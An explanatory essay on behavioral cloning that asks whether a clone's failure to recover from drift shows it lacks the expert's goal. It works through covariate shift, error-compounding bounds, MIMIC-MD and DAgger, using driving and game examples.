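# Do compounding errors in behavioral cloning show that clones lack the expert's goal?

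## Behavioral cloning and the argument from failed recovery

Behavioral cloning trains a machine to act by having it copy an expert. An engineer records the expert at work and trains a neural network to predict what the expert did in each recorded situation. The network then does the job itself. The method is old (Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN, which turned camera images into steering, dates from 1989) and still common in robotics. Its well-known weakness is that when a clone's own mistakes carry it into situations the expert never encountered, it often fails to recover, and each error makes the next more likely. One interpretation is that the clone learned the expert's motions but not the goal that directed them. But a clone might also fail because it lacks data or controls the machine badly, and neither is the same as lacking a goal.

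### A car half a metre off centre

Suppose a car has drifted half a metre from the centre of its lane, and the network steering it was trained only on recordings of centred driving. The *state* is the car's situation at one moment: its position in the lane, its heading, its speed and the road ahead. An *action* is a setting of the steering, throttle and brake. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The *expert* is the person or program that drove in the recordings, and a *demonstration* is one recorded drive, a sequence of states with the action the expert took in each.

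The *horizon*, T, is the number of steps in one run. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, trained a small driving clone that picks an action 20 times a second in a simulator, so a minute of driving has a horizon of 1,200. A *reward*, finally, is a number that scores how well things are going, say one point for every step the car spends near the centre. Reinforcement learning trains a policy to collect reward. Cloning does without it and penalizes disagreement with the expert instead. In the form that Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, gives, training searches for the network weights θ that minimize

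(1/M) Σⱼ ℓ(aⱼ, π_θ(sⱼ))

where sⱼ and aⱼ are the state and the expert's action in the j-th recorded pair, M is the number of pairs, π_θ is the policy, and ℓ is the penalty. For steering, ℓ is usually the squared difference between the two angles. Where the expert chooses from a short list of moves, it is −ln π_θ(aⱼ | sⱼ), which is large when the policy gave the expert's move a low probability.

No term in this sum measures where the car ends up, so the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes cloning as learning a map from states to actions without an explicit model of the reward. The sum also has no term for a car half a metre off centre, because the recordings contain no such cases. Two policies that steer identically near the centre therefore get the same training score, even if one turns back from half a metre out and the other turns into the ditch.

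Something close to this happens in practice. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) trained clones of a scripted robot arm on inputs that carried the same information and differed only in how the numbers were scaled. The clones had almost the same training error, but their success rates differed substantially, as did the gap between their actions and the script's in the states the clones themselves reached.

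A clone reaches such states because its actions determine what it meets next. In the notation of *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026), training minimizes the penalty under d_E, the distribution of observations in the demonstrations, whereas the policy has to perform under d_π, the distribution that its own actions produce. This mismatch is *covariate shift*. It doesn't take much to bring it about. At 18 miles an hour, the speed of Kieto's demonstrations, a car pointing one degree away from the lane's direction moves sideways at about 14 centimetres a second. It is half a metre out after some three and a half seconds, or about 70 decisions. The view through the windscreen now differs from anything in the recordings, the next steering angle is less reliable, and the car may drift further. (In the worst case the total cost grows with the square of the horizon. DAgger, a method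 that asks the expert to label the states the learner reaches, exists to close the gap.)

### The argument and what it means by a goal

From this pattern of failure one can argue as follows:

1. A system that has the expert's goal tends to return toward it when something displaces the system from its course.
2. Clones displaced from the expert's path often do not return.
3. So clones lack the expert's goal.

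As a working definition, a goal is something in a system that selects actions for the outcome they lead to, across differing circumstances. Rohin Shah's essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* shows why the circumstances have to differ by comparing two programs that play noughts and crosses perfectly. One searches ahead for the best move under the rules, and the other looks up each position in a giant table. Nobody could tell which was which by watching them play. But if the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the searching program still plays perfectly, while the table loses to almost anyone. For Shah, calling a system goal-directed means predicting what it will do in situations it hasn't met. The first premise applies that idea to displacement. Being half a metre off centre is a new situation, and a system with the goal of driving in the centre ought to steer back.

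A clone's failure to return to the lane centre doesn't by itself support the stronger claim that it has no goal at all. The clone might have the expert's goal, some other goal, or none. Suppose the network has come to select steering that keeps the car a fixed distance from the kerb. On the recorded roads, this keeps the car in the centre of the lane. Where the kerb bends away into a lay-by, the car competently follows it in. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) documents failures of this type in agents trained by reward. An agent that learned to reach a coin in a fixed place can, when the coin is elsewhere, navigate skilfully to the wrong spot. The paper distinguishes such cases from failures in which the skill itself breaks down. A car that wanders off the road at random looks more like a case of broken skill, but it and the car in the lay-by have both failed to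 return to the lane centre.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, makes the stronger claim about language models on different grounds. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he argued that a system trained to mimic people has no goal, because predicting the next word changes nothing in the world. Patel objected that a model that wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad seems to have the goal of getting problems right, and Sutton conceded that in mathematics a system can have the goal of finding a proof.

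Sutton reasons from the training objective, but the objective doesn't determine what a network ends up computing. Because the expert had a goal, one good way to predict a driver's steering is to work out where the driver is heading and which steering angle gets there. If the network learned this method, the clone would contain something that selects actions for their outcomes, even though training used no reward. Another good way, on familiar roads, is to match each view to a remembered angle. The two methods give the same predictions in situations the recordings cover and can differ only outside them, which is why behavior off the expert's path looks like promising evidence.

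The strength of the evidence depends on the word "tends" in the first premise, because it matters how often a system that had the goal would still fail in the same spot. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask how anyone could distinguish having a goal from having the possibility of achieving it. In one of their examples, a stone in a maze may or may not crave cheese, but it can't move, so its behavior doesn't show which. The driving equivalent is a car with jammed steering, and there are many lesser degrees of incapacity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that clones without the goal fail to return 95 times in 100, and clones with the goal but no data for off-centre states fail 90 times in 100. Then observing one failure multiplies the odds against the goal by 95/90, or about 1.06, which barely changes them. If clones with the goal failed only 5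 times in 100, one failure would multiply the odds by 19.

The second premise needs the word "often" because clones sometimes seem to recover. Kieto reports seeing the driving clone leave the lane or even the road, steer back and carry on, although its training data contained no demonstrations of recovery. The closest thing in the data was a jitter of at most 25 centimetres and three degrees at the start of each recording. These are one person's observations, without counts, and the clone received the lane's centre line as an input, which makes steering back much easier. Kieto has proposed a proper test but not yet run it. The car would start one, two or three metres to either side, at various angles. It would count as recovering if, within five seconds and without a collision, it got to less than half a metre from the centre and less than five degrees off the lane's direction, and stayed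 there for a second.

### Five explanations of a failed recovery

A failure to return does not show what caused it. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Physical AI* about a robot whose gripper closes on nothing: its estimate of the cup's position may be out of date, the grip may be wrong for the cup, or the motion may have come too late. There are at least five possible reasons why the car stays off centre.

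1. The clone has no goal. The network turns views into steering angles, and nothing in it selects an angle for where the car will end up. Off centre, it outputs whatever the fitted function happens to give there.
2. The clone has no data for those states. Training never constrained the steering at half a metre out, and the network may misread the unfamiliar view, for instance as the start of a bend. Something in it could still select actions for their outcomes wherever it reads the road correctly.
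3. The clone has no knowledge of what actions do there. To get back, a system needs some estimate of how far a given turn of the wheel will move the car. Recordings of centred driving contain only tiny corrections, which are a poor guide to large ones.
4. The environment amplifies small control errors. The car steers the right way but a little too hard or too late, overshoots the centre, and makes a larger error on the way back. After a few swings it leaves the road.
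5. The clone predicts a demonstrator who makes mistakes. If some of the recorded drivers wandered about their lanes, a car that is off centre probably has a careless driver, and the most accurate prediction is more careless driving. The network could contain everything needed to return and still not use it.

These explanations can all be true at once, and some are easier to test than others. One way to test for missing data is to add recordings that begin off centre, change nothing else, and see whether the car now returns. If it does, missing data was at least part of the problem. But the new recordings also teach the return directly, so success doesn't show that the clone already had the goal. It would be stronger evidence of a goal if a few corrections from the left of the lane produced returns from the right, or from twice as far out.

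More data of the old kind may not help. Park and Levine trained clones on an unlimited supply of new demonstrations, and on two tasks the clones that chose one action at a time still failed almost completely, while clones that committed to 25 actions at once did well. The amount of data can't have been the limit there, but coverage could have been, because the demonstrations kept to narrow paths. Park and Levine also found a cause not listed above. Their script, like a person, follows a plan that can't be inferred from the current state. When they had it draw a new plan at every step, the gap between the two kinds of clone narrowed but didn't close.

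If the car began to return once it had a model of its own dynamics, with no new driving from the expert, that would show it hadn't known what its actions do. Lecture slides from the University of Washington's *Imitation Learning* course describe a way to do this, which is to use the model to find actions that lead from unfamiliar states back to recorded ones and add these to the training data as corrections. This is easy when the dynamics are known but harder when they have to be learned, because a learned model is reliable only near the data. It also raises the same worry as before, since the engineer has chosen the recorded states as the place to return to. A cleaner test is whether the clone can predict where a given turn of the wheel will take the car, though even that wouldn't be quite enough. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action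 Models* (2026) distinguishes systems that predict the future to reproduce observed behavior from systems that predict it to compare the consequences of actions, and the clone could pick out the turn that leads back to the centre only by making such a comparison.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to take both ignorance and amplification seriously. It constructs pairs of systems, each with its own expert. Each system settles down if left alone, and each expert keeps its own system steady but would destabilize the other. The learner can't tell from the demonstrations which system it faces, and if it copies them closely enough to score well on them, it destabilizes one of the two. For smooth policies with simple noise, the learner's error when it controls the system then exceeds its error on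 the expert's states by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. A learner could avoid this if it knew the dynamics, though perhaps only with a great deal of computation, or if its expert had covered a sufficiently spread-out range of states.

The result matters for the argument from failed recovery because it holds for any method that learns from the demonstrations alone, including inverse reinforcement learning, which first infers the reward the expert is pursuing. Under these conditions, the errors of a learner with an explicit estimate of the expert's goal grow exponentially, as a plain clone's do.

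Amplified control error is recognizable in a car because the first correction goes the right way but the swings then grow, and driving slower or on an easier road fixes the problem with no change to the network. In a simulation of one of their systems, Simchowitz and colleagues found that applying no control, or random control, eventually beat every learned policy, since the system settled by itself if the controller didn't make it worse. Amplification may still not fully explain why robot clones fail. Park and Levine report that a clone performed well when it acted on a state that was out of date by a random delay of up to nine steps, although it chose a fresh action at every step and so had as many chances to err as a clone acting on the current state.

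A mistaken demonstrator can't explain the original example, because every recorded driver there kept to the centre. That explanation requires recordings that mix good and bad driving, which are normal when the demonstrators are people. Santana notes that human demonstrators overshoot turns, hesitate and move jerkily, and that even a perfect copy reproduces these faults. A clone that drives better when the engineer tells it that the driver is skilled would support the explanation. If the same network, with the same weights, stays off centre under the label "novice" and returns under the label "professional", it was able to return all along.

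The remaining explanation is that the clone has no goal, which gains support mostly as the other explanations are ruled out. The strongest case would be a clone that fails to recover even though its data cover the state, it correctly predicts the effects of steering, the car is easy to control and the demonstrators were good. A clone that repeats its last steering angle regardless of the road would fit this description. Park and Levine mention such copying as one possible reason why clones that are also given their recent history can match the recordings better but perform worse.

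Another approach is to hold the difficulty fixed and look inside the system. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, warn that consistent failure may reflect limited capability rather than a missing goal. They tested a language model on grid mazes. Its moves got worse as the mazes grew larger and denser, but reflecting or rotating a maze, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference. They also decoded the approximate locations of the model and the goal from the model's internal activity, and its moves were broadly consistent with those locations. For the drifting car, researchers could similarly look for a representation of the lane centre's position in the network's activity, alter it, and check whether the steering changes to match.

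## The quadratic bound on a clone's error

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved that a clone's errors can cost an amount that grows with the square of the horizon. Score every step of a task with a cost between 0 and 1, and write J for the expected total over T steps. If a clone picks a different action from the expert with probability ε, averaged over the states the expert visits, then

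J(clone) ≤ J(expert) + εT²

The argument from failed recovery starts from errors that grow, so it matters what this theorem assumes and which learners it applies to.

### From one mistake to the square of the horizon

Take a clone that has a chance ε of a mistake at every step for as long as it stays on the expert's path. To make its first mistake at step t, it must get through t − 1 steps without one and then err, which has probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). Now assume the worst about what follows: the clone is lost for good, and it pays a cost of 1 at the step where it erred and at every step after that. This comes to T − t + 1 steps. Multiplying the probability by the cost and adding over every possible t gives the expected loss, as Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) set out in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*:

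Tε + (T − 1)ε(1 − ε) + … + ε(1 − ε)^(T−1)

When εT is small, the factors of (1 − ε) are close to one, so the sum is approximately ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1), or εT(T + 1)/2. A longer run raises this sum because it gives the clone more chances to make its first mistake and more steps to be lost in afterwards.

With ε = 0.001, the expected loss is about 4.9 at T = 100 and 18.8 at T = 200, so doubling the horizon nearly quadruples it. If each mistake added loss only on the step where it happened, the losses would be 0.1 and 0.2. The table also includes the theorem's upper bound and two cases that lie between these.

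| After a mistake (ε = 0.001) | Loss at T = 100 | Loss at T = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| The clone loses that step only | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| The clone has a 1 in 10 chance of returning at each later step | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| The clone stays wrong until another error cancels the first | 4.7 | 17.7 |
| The clone never returns | 4.9 | 18.8 |
| Upper limit, εT² | 10 | 40 |

The example of cancelling errors comes from Kääriäinen, and Sokolov (2018) works through it in the lecture *Behavioral Cloning*. A program labels each item in a sequence 0 or 1, and the correct label happens to be the same for every item. The program repeats its previous label, except that with probability ε it switches. After one switch, every label is wrong until the next switch. The program recovers only as often as it errs, so its losses grow almost as fast as those of a clone that never recovers. By contrast, a clone that takes ten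 steps on average to recover has several times the losses of one that errs for a single step, but its losses only about double when the horizon doubles.

The quadratic growth depends on the assumption that a lost clone stays lost, or at least returns very rarely. Ross and Bagnell needed a guarantee that holds in the worst case, where nothing brings the clone back. The assumption isn't based on observations of clones, so citing the bound as evidence that they can't recover would be circular.

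The growth also can't stay quadratic indefinitely, because a clone can't lose more than T steps out of T. A minute of driving has 1,200 steps, but εT² is 1,440, so the bound doesn't limit the loss at that length. The clone that never returns loses about 502 steps.

The theorem doesn't require the chance of a mistake to be the same at every step. Let ε₁, ε₂ and so on be the clone's error at each step on the expert's states. In the proof Sokolov gives, if the clone has made no mistake before step t, it is still where the expert would be, and its extra cost is at most the chance that it errs now. If it has already made a mistake, the proof counts the full cost of 1. The chance that it has already erred is at most ε₁ + … + ε_(t−1), so the extra cost at step t is at most ε₁ + … + ε_t. Summing over the whole run counts each of the T errors at most T times. The errors average ε, so they sum to εT,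 and the total extra cost is at most εT².

The timing of errors also explains why the upper limit in the table is about twice the loss of the clone that never returns. That clone loses all T steps if it errs at the first step and one step if it errs at the last, so it loses an average of about T/2 steps per error when errors are evenly spread. A clone reaches the full εT² only if it makes all its mistakes at the start.

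### An example with three states

Ross and Bagnell's example has this form. It has three states, s₀, s₁ and s₂, and two actions, a₁ and a₂. Every run starts in s₀. The expert picks a₁ there, which leads to s₁, and then stays in s₁ by picking a₂ for the rest of the run. It never visits s₂, where it would pick a₁.

The clone behaves like the expert in s₁, but in s₀ it picks a₂ with probability εT (so ε can be at most 1/T). This takes it to s₂, where it keeps picking a₂ and is wrong every time. The expert spends only one of its T steps in s₀, so the clone's average error on the expert's states is εT × 1/T = ε. Its expected cost is εT × T = εT². With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the clone has a one in ten chance of losing 100 steps, an expected loss of 10. With T = 200, it has a one in five chance of losing 200, an expected loss of 40. The example meets the upper limit exactly, so the bound is tight,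 as *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) notes.

If the cost counts disagreements with the expert, s₂ isn't a difficult state, since choosing a₁ there would incur no cost. The clone incurs a cost at every step of the run because the example stipulates that it chooses a₂.

Rajaraman and colleagues point out that cloning wouldn't produce such a policy in this example. A single demonstration contains the expert's actions in s₀ and s₁. The expert is deterministic, meaning that it always does the same thing in the same state at the same step, so a clone that copies those two actions never reaches s₂ and loses nothing. The example shows that a policy with error ε *can* lose εT², but not that a learner with a reasonable number of demonstrations will end up with that policy. The example still matters, because a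 neural network that reads s₀ from a camera image might occasionally get it wrong, but it leaves open whether a better method could avoid compounding altogether.

### A limit on every learner

Rajaraman and colleagues answered that question for tasks with a finite number of states, |S|, and a learner that has N demonstrations. The learner doesn't observe the reward, which lies between 0 and 1 at each step. Its loss is how far its expected total reward falls below the expert's. They proved that for every learner there is some task on which the expected loss is at least of order |S|T²/N or T, whichever is smaller. ("Of order" means up to a constant factor that doesn't depend on |S|, T or N.) They also proved that the expected loss from plain cloning of a deterministic expert never exceeds this order. In the worst case, then, no method improves on cloning by more than a constant factor.

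The proof uses a task with one very common state, a number of rare states, and a trap. If the learner chooses the expert's action, the next state is a new random draw in which each rare state has probability 1/(N + 1) and the common state has the remaining probability. Any other action leads to the trap, which has no exit and gives no reward. The expert's action in a given state can differ between steps, so the learner can't infer what the expert would do in a rare state at step 41 from a demonstration of the same state at step 40.

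Suppose there are 11 rare states, two actions and 2,000 demonstrations. At each step, the learner is in a rare state with probability 11/2,001. The probability that none of the demonstrations visits that state at that step is about 0.37, in which case the learner has to guess and is wrong half the time. It therefore makes about one mistake in a thousand steps. The expected loss is about 4.9 over 100 steps and 19 over 200, almost the same as for the clone that never returns. But these figures are averages over the possible experts and apply to any learner, without assuming that it behaves badly.

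It might seem that a learner could do better by asking the expert for help. Rajaraman and colleagues allow for this with a learner that acts in the task for N practice runs and can ask, in each state it reaches, what the expert would do. The limit stays the same. If the learner departs from the expert's advice, it falls into the trap and learns nothing more from that run, so its best plan is to follow the advice to the end. It then has N runs of expert behavior, which is what the demonstrations would have given it. (DAgger, which relies on such questions, therefore can't beat cloning in the worst case. It can do much better where an expert who takes over after a wrong action loses little.)

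Both kinds of learner fail because they have no information about what the expert would do in states they haven't visited, or where actions taken there would lead.

A learner could also be given the expert's goal by telling it that the trap is bad and that it earns a point for every step spent outside. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because its learners never observe the reward, but the outcome is easy to work out from the construction. In an unfamiliar state, the learner wants to stay out of the trap but has no information about which of the two actions will keep it out, so it guesses and is wrong half the time, just as a clone with no goal would be. Once inside the trap, it never returns, and neither would the expert.

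In this task, failure to recover is equally likely whether or not the learner has the goal, so observing it doesn't change the odds that the learner has the goal. A learner that lacks the goal, lacks data, or doesn't know what its actions do can reach the bound, so reaching it doesn't show which of these deficits the learner has.

### What knowing the transitions is worth

The limit falls if the learner knows the *transitions*, the probability of each next state given the current state and action. For that case Rajaraman and colleagues designed an algorithm called MIMIC-MD, where MD stands for "minimum distance". It works as follows:

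1. It divides the demonstrations at random into two halves.
2. In every state that occurs in the first half at a given step, it copies the expert's action.
3. From the second half, it picks out the runs that at some point enter a state missing from the first half. It records how often the expert is in each state, taking each action, at each step from then on.
4. It uses the transitions to calculate how often any candidate policy would be in those situations, and it chooses actions for the unfamiliar states so that its own frequencies come as close as possible to the expert's.

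On the road, most drives that strayed to an unfamiliar position might be back near the centre a second later. Given how the car responds to steering, the algorithm can choose steering that brings the car back in the same time. Plain cloning has no basis for this choice because its training score doesn't cover unfamiliar states.

The expected loss of MIMIC-MD is at most of order |S|T^(3/2)/N. A second bound, T√(|S|/N), is lower when demonstrations are scarce. Under the first bound, doubling the horizon multiplies the worst-case loss by about 2.8, compared with 4 under the quadratic bound. The improvement comes from how little MIMIC-MD has to estimate. By step t, the probability that a run has entered an unfamiliar state is at most about |S|t/N. A learner that cannot recover adds all of that probability to its expected loss at step t, whereas MIMIC-MD adds only its error in estimating the expert's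 frequencies within those runs, which is about √(|S|/N) × √(|S|t/N), or |S|√t/N. Summing √t over the run gives T^(3/2).

A follow-up paper, *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021), attributes the improvement to recovery. To beat the quadratic rate, a learner has to undo its earlier mistakes, and a driver who has left the road can plan a way back only by knowing where each action leads. The paper also shows that a computer can find the policy in a reasonable time, and that with three or more states no learner can in general do better than order T^(3/2)/N, even when it knows the transitions perfectly.

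MIMIC-MD does not estimate the expert's reward, but in unfamiliar states it selects actions by where they lead, aiming to be where the expert would have been. That aim is at least a candidate for a goal under the working definition, so one could take the result as support for the idea that goals produce recovery. But the algorithm works from the same kind of demonstrations as the clone, and it can pursue its aim only because it is also given the transitions.

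In other tasks, the learner needs to know only the goal, and knowing the transitions doesn't help. Rajaraman and colleagues construct one in which the learner stays in its starting state for the whole run whatever it does, and only the expert's action earns a reward. If the demonstrations don't include that starting state, the learner can lose all T steps, which gives a limit of order |S|T/N. A learner that knew which action earns the reward would lose nothing. In the task with the trap, by contrast, the learner could know the goal and still not know how to reach it.

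The two kinds of knowledge can also be combined. The 2021 paper covers the case where the learner may assume that the expert is *optimal*, meaning that its actions earn the highest possible total of some reward. This is a mathematical version of assuming that the expert has a goal and is good at pursuing it. When the transitions are unknown, the worst-case limit is still of order |S|T²/N even with this assumption.

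Knowing that the expert is optimal can help when the transitions are known. One of the paper's examples has four states. The learner usually waits in the first, and at each step it has a chance of about 1 in N of moving to a fork. One branch leads to a state that gives a point at every later step, and the other leads to a state that gives nothing. An arbitrary expert might take the good branch at step 10 and the bad one at step 11, with no pattern across steps. To match the expert's total, the learner has to estimate how often the expert takes each branch, although many of the expert's choices are missing from the demonstrations. This produces the T^(3/2)/N rate. An optimal expert always takes the good branch, so seeing its choice at the fork once is enough to know what it would do there at any other step. The paper proves that for any reward that makes the expert optimal in this example,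 an algorithm can keep the loss to order T/N, up to a logarithmic factor, with probability 0.99.

In these results, assuming that the expert is pursuing a goal helps a learner only when the learner also knows how actions change the state. This makes it harder to infer from a failed recovery that a clone lacks the expert's goal, since a clone that had worked out the goal but not these transitions might get no benefit from it.

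### Whether real tasks are kinder

One can object that no road is like the task with the trap, where an unfamiliar state gives no hint of which action is safe. Half a metre left of centre is a mirror image of half a metre right of centre, and turning the wheel left moves a forward-moving car left on practically any road. A system with the goal of driving in the centre could use such regularities to work out what to do. A car's failure to return to the centre would then be evidence that it lacks the goal, even though failure in the worst case isn't.

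The objection is correct about the theorem. Such a lower bound shows that each learner fails on *some* task, but it doesn't estimate how well learners drive on roads. It is hardly usable there, because almost every camera image is new. If each image is a state, |S| is far larger than N, and the formula gives only the trivial result that a clone can lose everything. Clones that drive at all must be using similarities between images they have seen and images they haven't.

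But that also weakens the objection, because regularities help systems that have no goal. A network that has fitted a smooth function to steering angles may extend it correctly from ten centimetres off the lane centre to fifty without representing the centre as something to reach. A clone can also avoid quadratic growth in error without having a goal. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that, when the expert is deterministic and the learner's class of policies can represent it, applying one policy at every step and training it with the logarithmic penalty is enough.

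Sometimes a robot's controller corrects errors for the clone. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) analyses robots whose clone outputs a target position, while a conventional controller moves the joint there. The controller's stiffness sets how strongly it pulls the joint toward the target, and its damping sets how strongly it resists speed. In a simple model of such a joint, random errors in the clone's targets cause larger position errors when the stiffness is high and smaller ones when the damping is high. The clone's error on held-out demonstrations can therefore rank controller settings wrongly. An engineer could make the robot stray less by changing these two settings, without changing the clone's goals.

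Ross and Bagnell's theorem counts each action as either right or wrong, which suits a choice between a few moves. A predicted steering angle is almost never exactly right, so under that count ε is close to 1 and the theorem gives no useful guarantee. With other measures of error, the growth can be much faster than quadratic. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) bounds the loss by C(T) × ε, where C(T) measures how fast errors compound in the environment. It gives a case in which the error of a policy that sees only the current state can compound as 2^T. If the policy instead commits to k actions at a time and predicts the demonstrator well over all of them, the bound is of order (k + 1)^(T/k). For T = 100 and k = 25, that is about 457,000 instead of a 31-digit number. A policy that acts on delayed states gets the same reduction. These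 are worst-case figures, not forecasts for any robot, but they show how much the guarantee can depend on the timing of a policy's inputs and outputs.

The objection works only if the clone has also learned the regularities that a goal-seeker would exploit. A clone trained on centred driving may never have learned whether the wheel has the same effect half a metre off centre as it does in the centre, which is a fact about transitions. Such a clone is in much the same position as the learner in front of the trap.

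Measurements on simulated bodies suggest that how well cloning works depends heavily on the task. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) compares ways of learning from an expert when the learner has only partial information about the state. Cloning was competitive on an easier walker task but fell short on a humanoid and a dog, and the clones' losses depended strongly on the horizon. Other work had found little such dependence when the clone could represent the expert's policy, so the paper suggests that the more fundamental cause may be the clone's inability to represent that policy, rather than too few demonstrations. The cloning objective contained no reward for any of the three bodies, so the lack of one can't by itself explain why cloning did better on the walker. Lacking a goal could still do little harm on the walker and a great deal on the humanoid.

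## DAgger, and when cloning works without it

An engineer who suspects that a clone fails for lack of data can use DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which runs the clone and asks the expert what to do in the states it reaches. The clone often learns to recover from its mistakes this way. The improvement shows that the missing labels mattered, but it is harder to say whether they gave the clone a goal or only more reactions. Cloning without DAgger can also work well over long runs, or its errors can grow exponentially, for reasons unrelated to goals.

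### Asking the expert about the clone's mistakes

For a car, the algorithm of Ross and colleagues goes as follows:

1. The expert drives, and the engineer trains a first clone on the recordings.
2. The clone drives. In every state it reaches, the expert names the action it would have taken, but the clone's own action moves the car.
3. The engineer adds these states, with the expert's answers, to all the data collected so far.
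4. The engineer trains a new clone on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a set number of rounds, and the engineer keeps the clone that does best on a validation test.

In an optional variant, the expert chooses the action at each step with probability β, which shrinks from round to round. The first clones make many mistakes, and without the expert's help they would fill the data with states that later clones never reach.

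In the three-state example from the previous section, the clone ended up in s₂ in one run out of ten and lost all 100 steps of that run. Under DAgger, the expert labels s₂ with a₁ the first time the clone gets there. If the new clone learns that label but still errs in s₀ as often as before, it loses one step in one run out of ten, so its expected loss falls from 10 to 0.1.

### What one wrong action costs

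Ross and colleagues prove that after enough rounds at least one of the clones satisfies

J(clone) ≤ J(expert) + uTε + a constant

Here ε is the error on the states that the clones reach, whereas in the quadratic bound it was the error on the expert's states. The task's *recoverability*, u, is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When u is small, the expert can easily recover from a mistake. The number of rounds needed is of order uT, up to a logarithmic factor.

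The proof compares a series of imaginary runs. In each, the clone acts for the first t steps and the expert acts for the rest, so t = 0 is the expert's run and t = T is the clone's. Raising t by one changes who acts at a single step, and the expert still acts at every later step. This adds at most u, and only if the clone picks a different action from the expert, which happens with probability ε on average. The T changes therefore add at most uTε in total.

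With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, and leaving out the constant, the extra cost is at most 0.1 when u = 1, 1 when u = 10, and 10 when u = 100, which matches the quadratic bound. On a wide, empty road, u is small because an expert who takes over at a bad steering angle soon returns to the centre. On a cliff road, one bad angle can add cost at every remaining step, so u can be large. The trap in the previous section is like the cliff road, because even the expert can't leave it.

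The definition of u compares two futures in which the expert does all the later driving, so u doesn't depend on what the clone would do after its mistake. The clone affects u only in Ross and colleagues' version, which counts just the states the clone can reach. Foster and colleagues define the same quantity in terms of reward and remove even that dependence by taking the largest value over all states. A clone with the expert's goal and a clone with no goal therefore have the same u on the same road. In a recoverable task, the expert could get back after a mistake, but a clone may still wander for the whole run.

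If u is large, even a system with the right goal and perfect skill might not return, so a clone's failure to return is weak evidence that it lacks either. If u is small, the expert would find a way back, so the failure can't be explained by an environment that makes recovery impossible. The clone may still have lacked data, knowledge of the dynamics, or the expert's goal.

### Karts, Mario and handwriting

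Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and a reading task. In *Super Tux Kart*, a human steered a kart around a track floating in space, and the learner chose the steering from the game image five times a second. More laps of ordinary demonstrations did not improve the clone, because the laps were nearly alike and contained no recoveries. DAgger used one lap per round, about 1,000 labelled images. After five rounds the kart almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did. SMILe, an earlier method that mixes policies at random, still produced about two falls per lap after 20 rounds.

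In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, and it could simulate the consequences of its actions exactly. The learner saw only features of the image. The plain clone often got stuck against an obstacle, because the expert always jumped well before reaching one and the recordings never showed what to do right next to it. With DAgger, the learner could get unstuck. Stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, and Mario covered 2,980 on average when the expert acted only in the first round, and 3,030 when the expert's share of the actions halved each round. Ross and colleagues suggest that the expert's occasional actions freed Mario, which produced more varied data.

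In the reading task, a program identified handwritten words letter by letter, using its previous guess as a clue to the next letter. A classifier that ignored the previous letter got 82% of characters right. Training with the correct previous letter raised this to 83.6%, and training with the learner's own previous guesses, as DAgger does, raised it to 85.5%. The gain is small because a wrong guess changes only a small part of the next input. DAgger helped here even though few people would describe the program as steering back toward a goal.

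### What the labels repair

These results fit the lack-of-data explanation well. In both games, more data of the old kind did not help, but labels for the states the clone reached helped a lot. However, those labels may have done more than supply missing data. A single rule, to find the centre and steer toward it, fits the labels from many off-centre positions, so training may come to favour that rule over remembered steering angles. DAgger would then have given the clone a goal it lacked before, and its absence would partly explain the original failure.

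The kart controller shows that recovery doesn't require this. It shrinks the image to 25 by 19 pixels, takes three colour values from each pixel, multiplies each of the 1,425 values by a fixed weight, and adds the results and a constant to get the steering angle. The controller before DAgger has the same form with different weights. Neither version predicts where the kart will go or compares one steering angle with another, so under this report's working definition it would be odd to say that DAgger gave the kart a goal. DAgger gave it better reactions, which were enough to keep it on the track. Anyone who counts every feedback controller, even a thermostat, as having a goal would have trouble explaining why the same kind of weighted sum lacked one a few rounds earlier.

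DAgger can also succeed because a correction is easier to learn than the action it corrects. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first action follows a very complicated pattern. A clone needs a great many demonstrations to learn that pattern, and fails without them. Correcting a mistake in the first step at the second is simple, so a learner that can query the expert needs only a handful of runs to learn the correction, and does so without learning to copy the first action.

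### Long runs without DAgger

Foster and colleagues show that one shared policy and the logarithmic penalty are enough to avoid quadratic growth. Their result depends on judging complete runs. The penalty summed over all the steps of a run is the negative logarithm of the probability the policy gives to the expert's whole sequence of actions.

Let P be the number of candidate policies the learner chooses from, N the number of demonstrations and R the largest possible total reward in a run. If the expert is deterministic and is itself one of the candidates, then with probability at least 1 − δ

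J(expert) − J(clone) ≤ 8R ln(2P/δ)/N

where J now stands for expected total reward. The horizon T doesn't appear on the right, but it can enter through R or through P. If the task pays up to one point per step, R equals T. If the learner fits a separate policy for each step, the number of combinations multiplies, and ln P grows in proportion to T. The table gives the resulting bounds, leaving out constants. P₁ is the largest number of candidates for any single step.

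| Reward | One policy shared across steps | A separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total of at most R, however long the run | R ln P / N | T R ln P₁ / N |
| Up to one point per step (R = T) | T ln P / N | T² ln P₁ / N |

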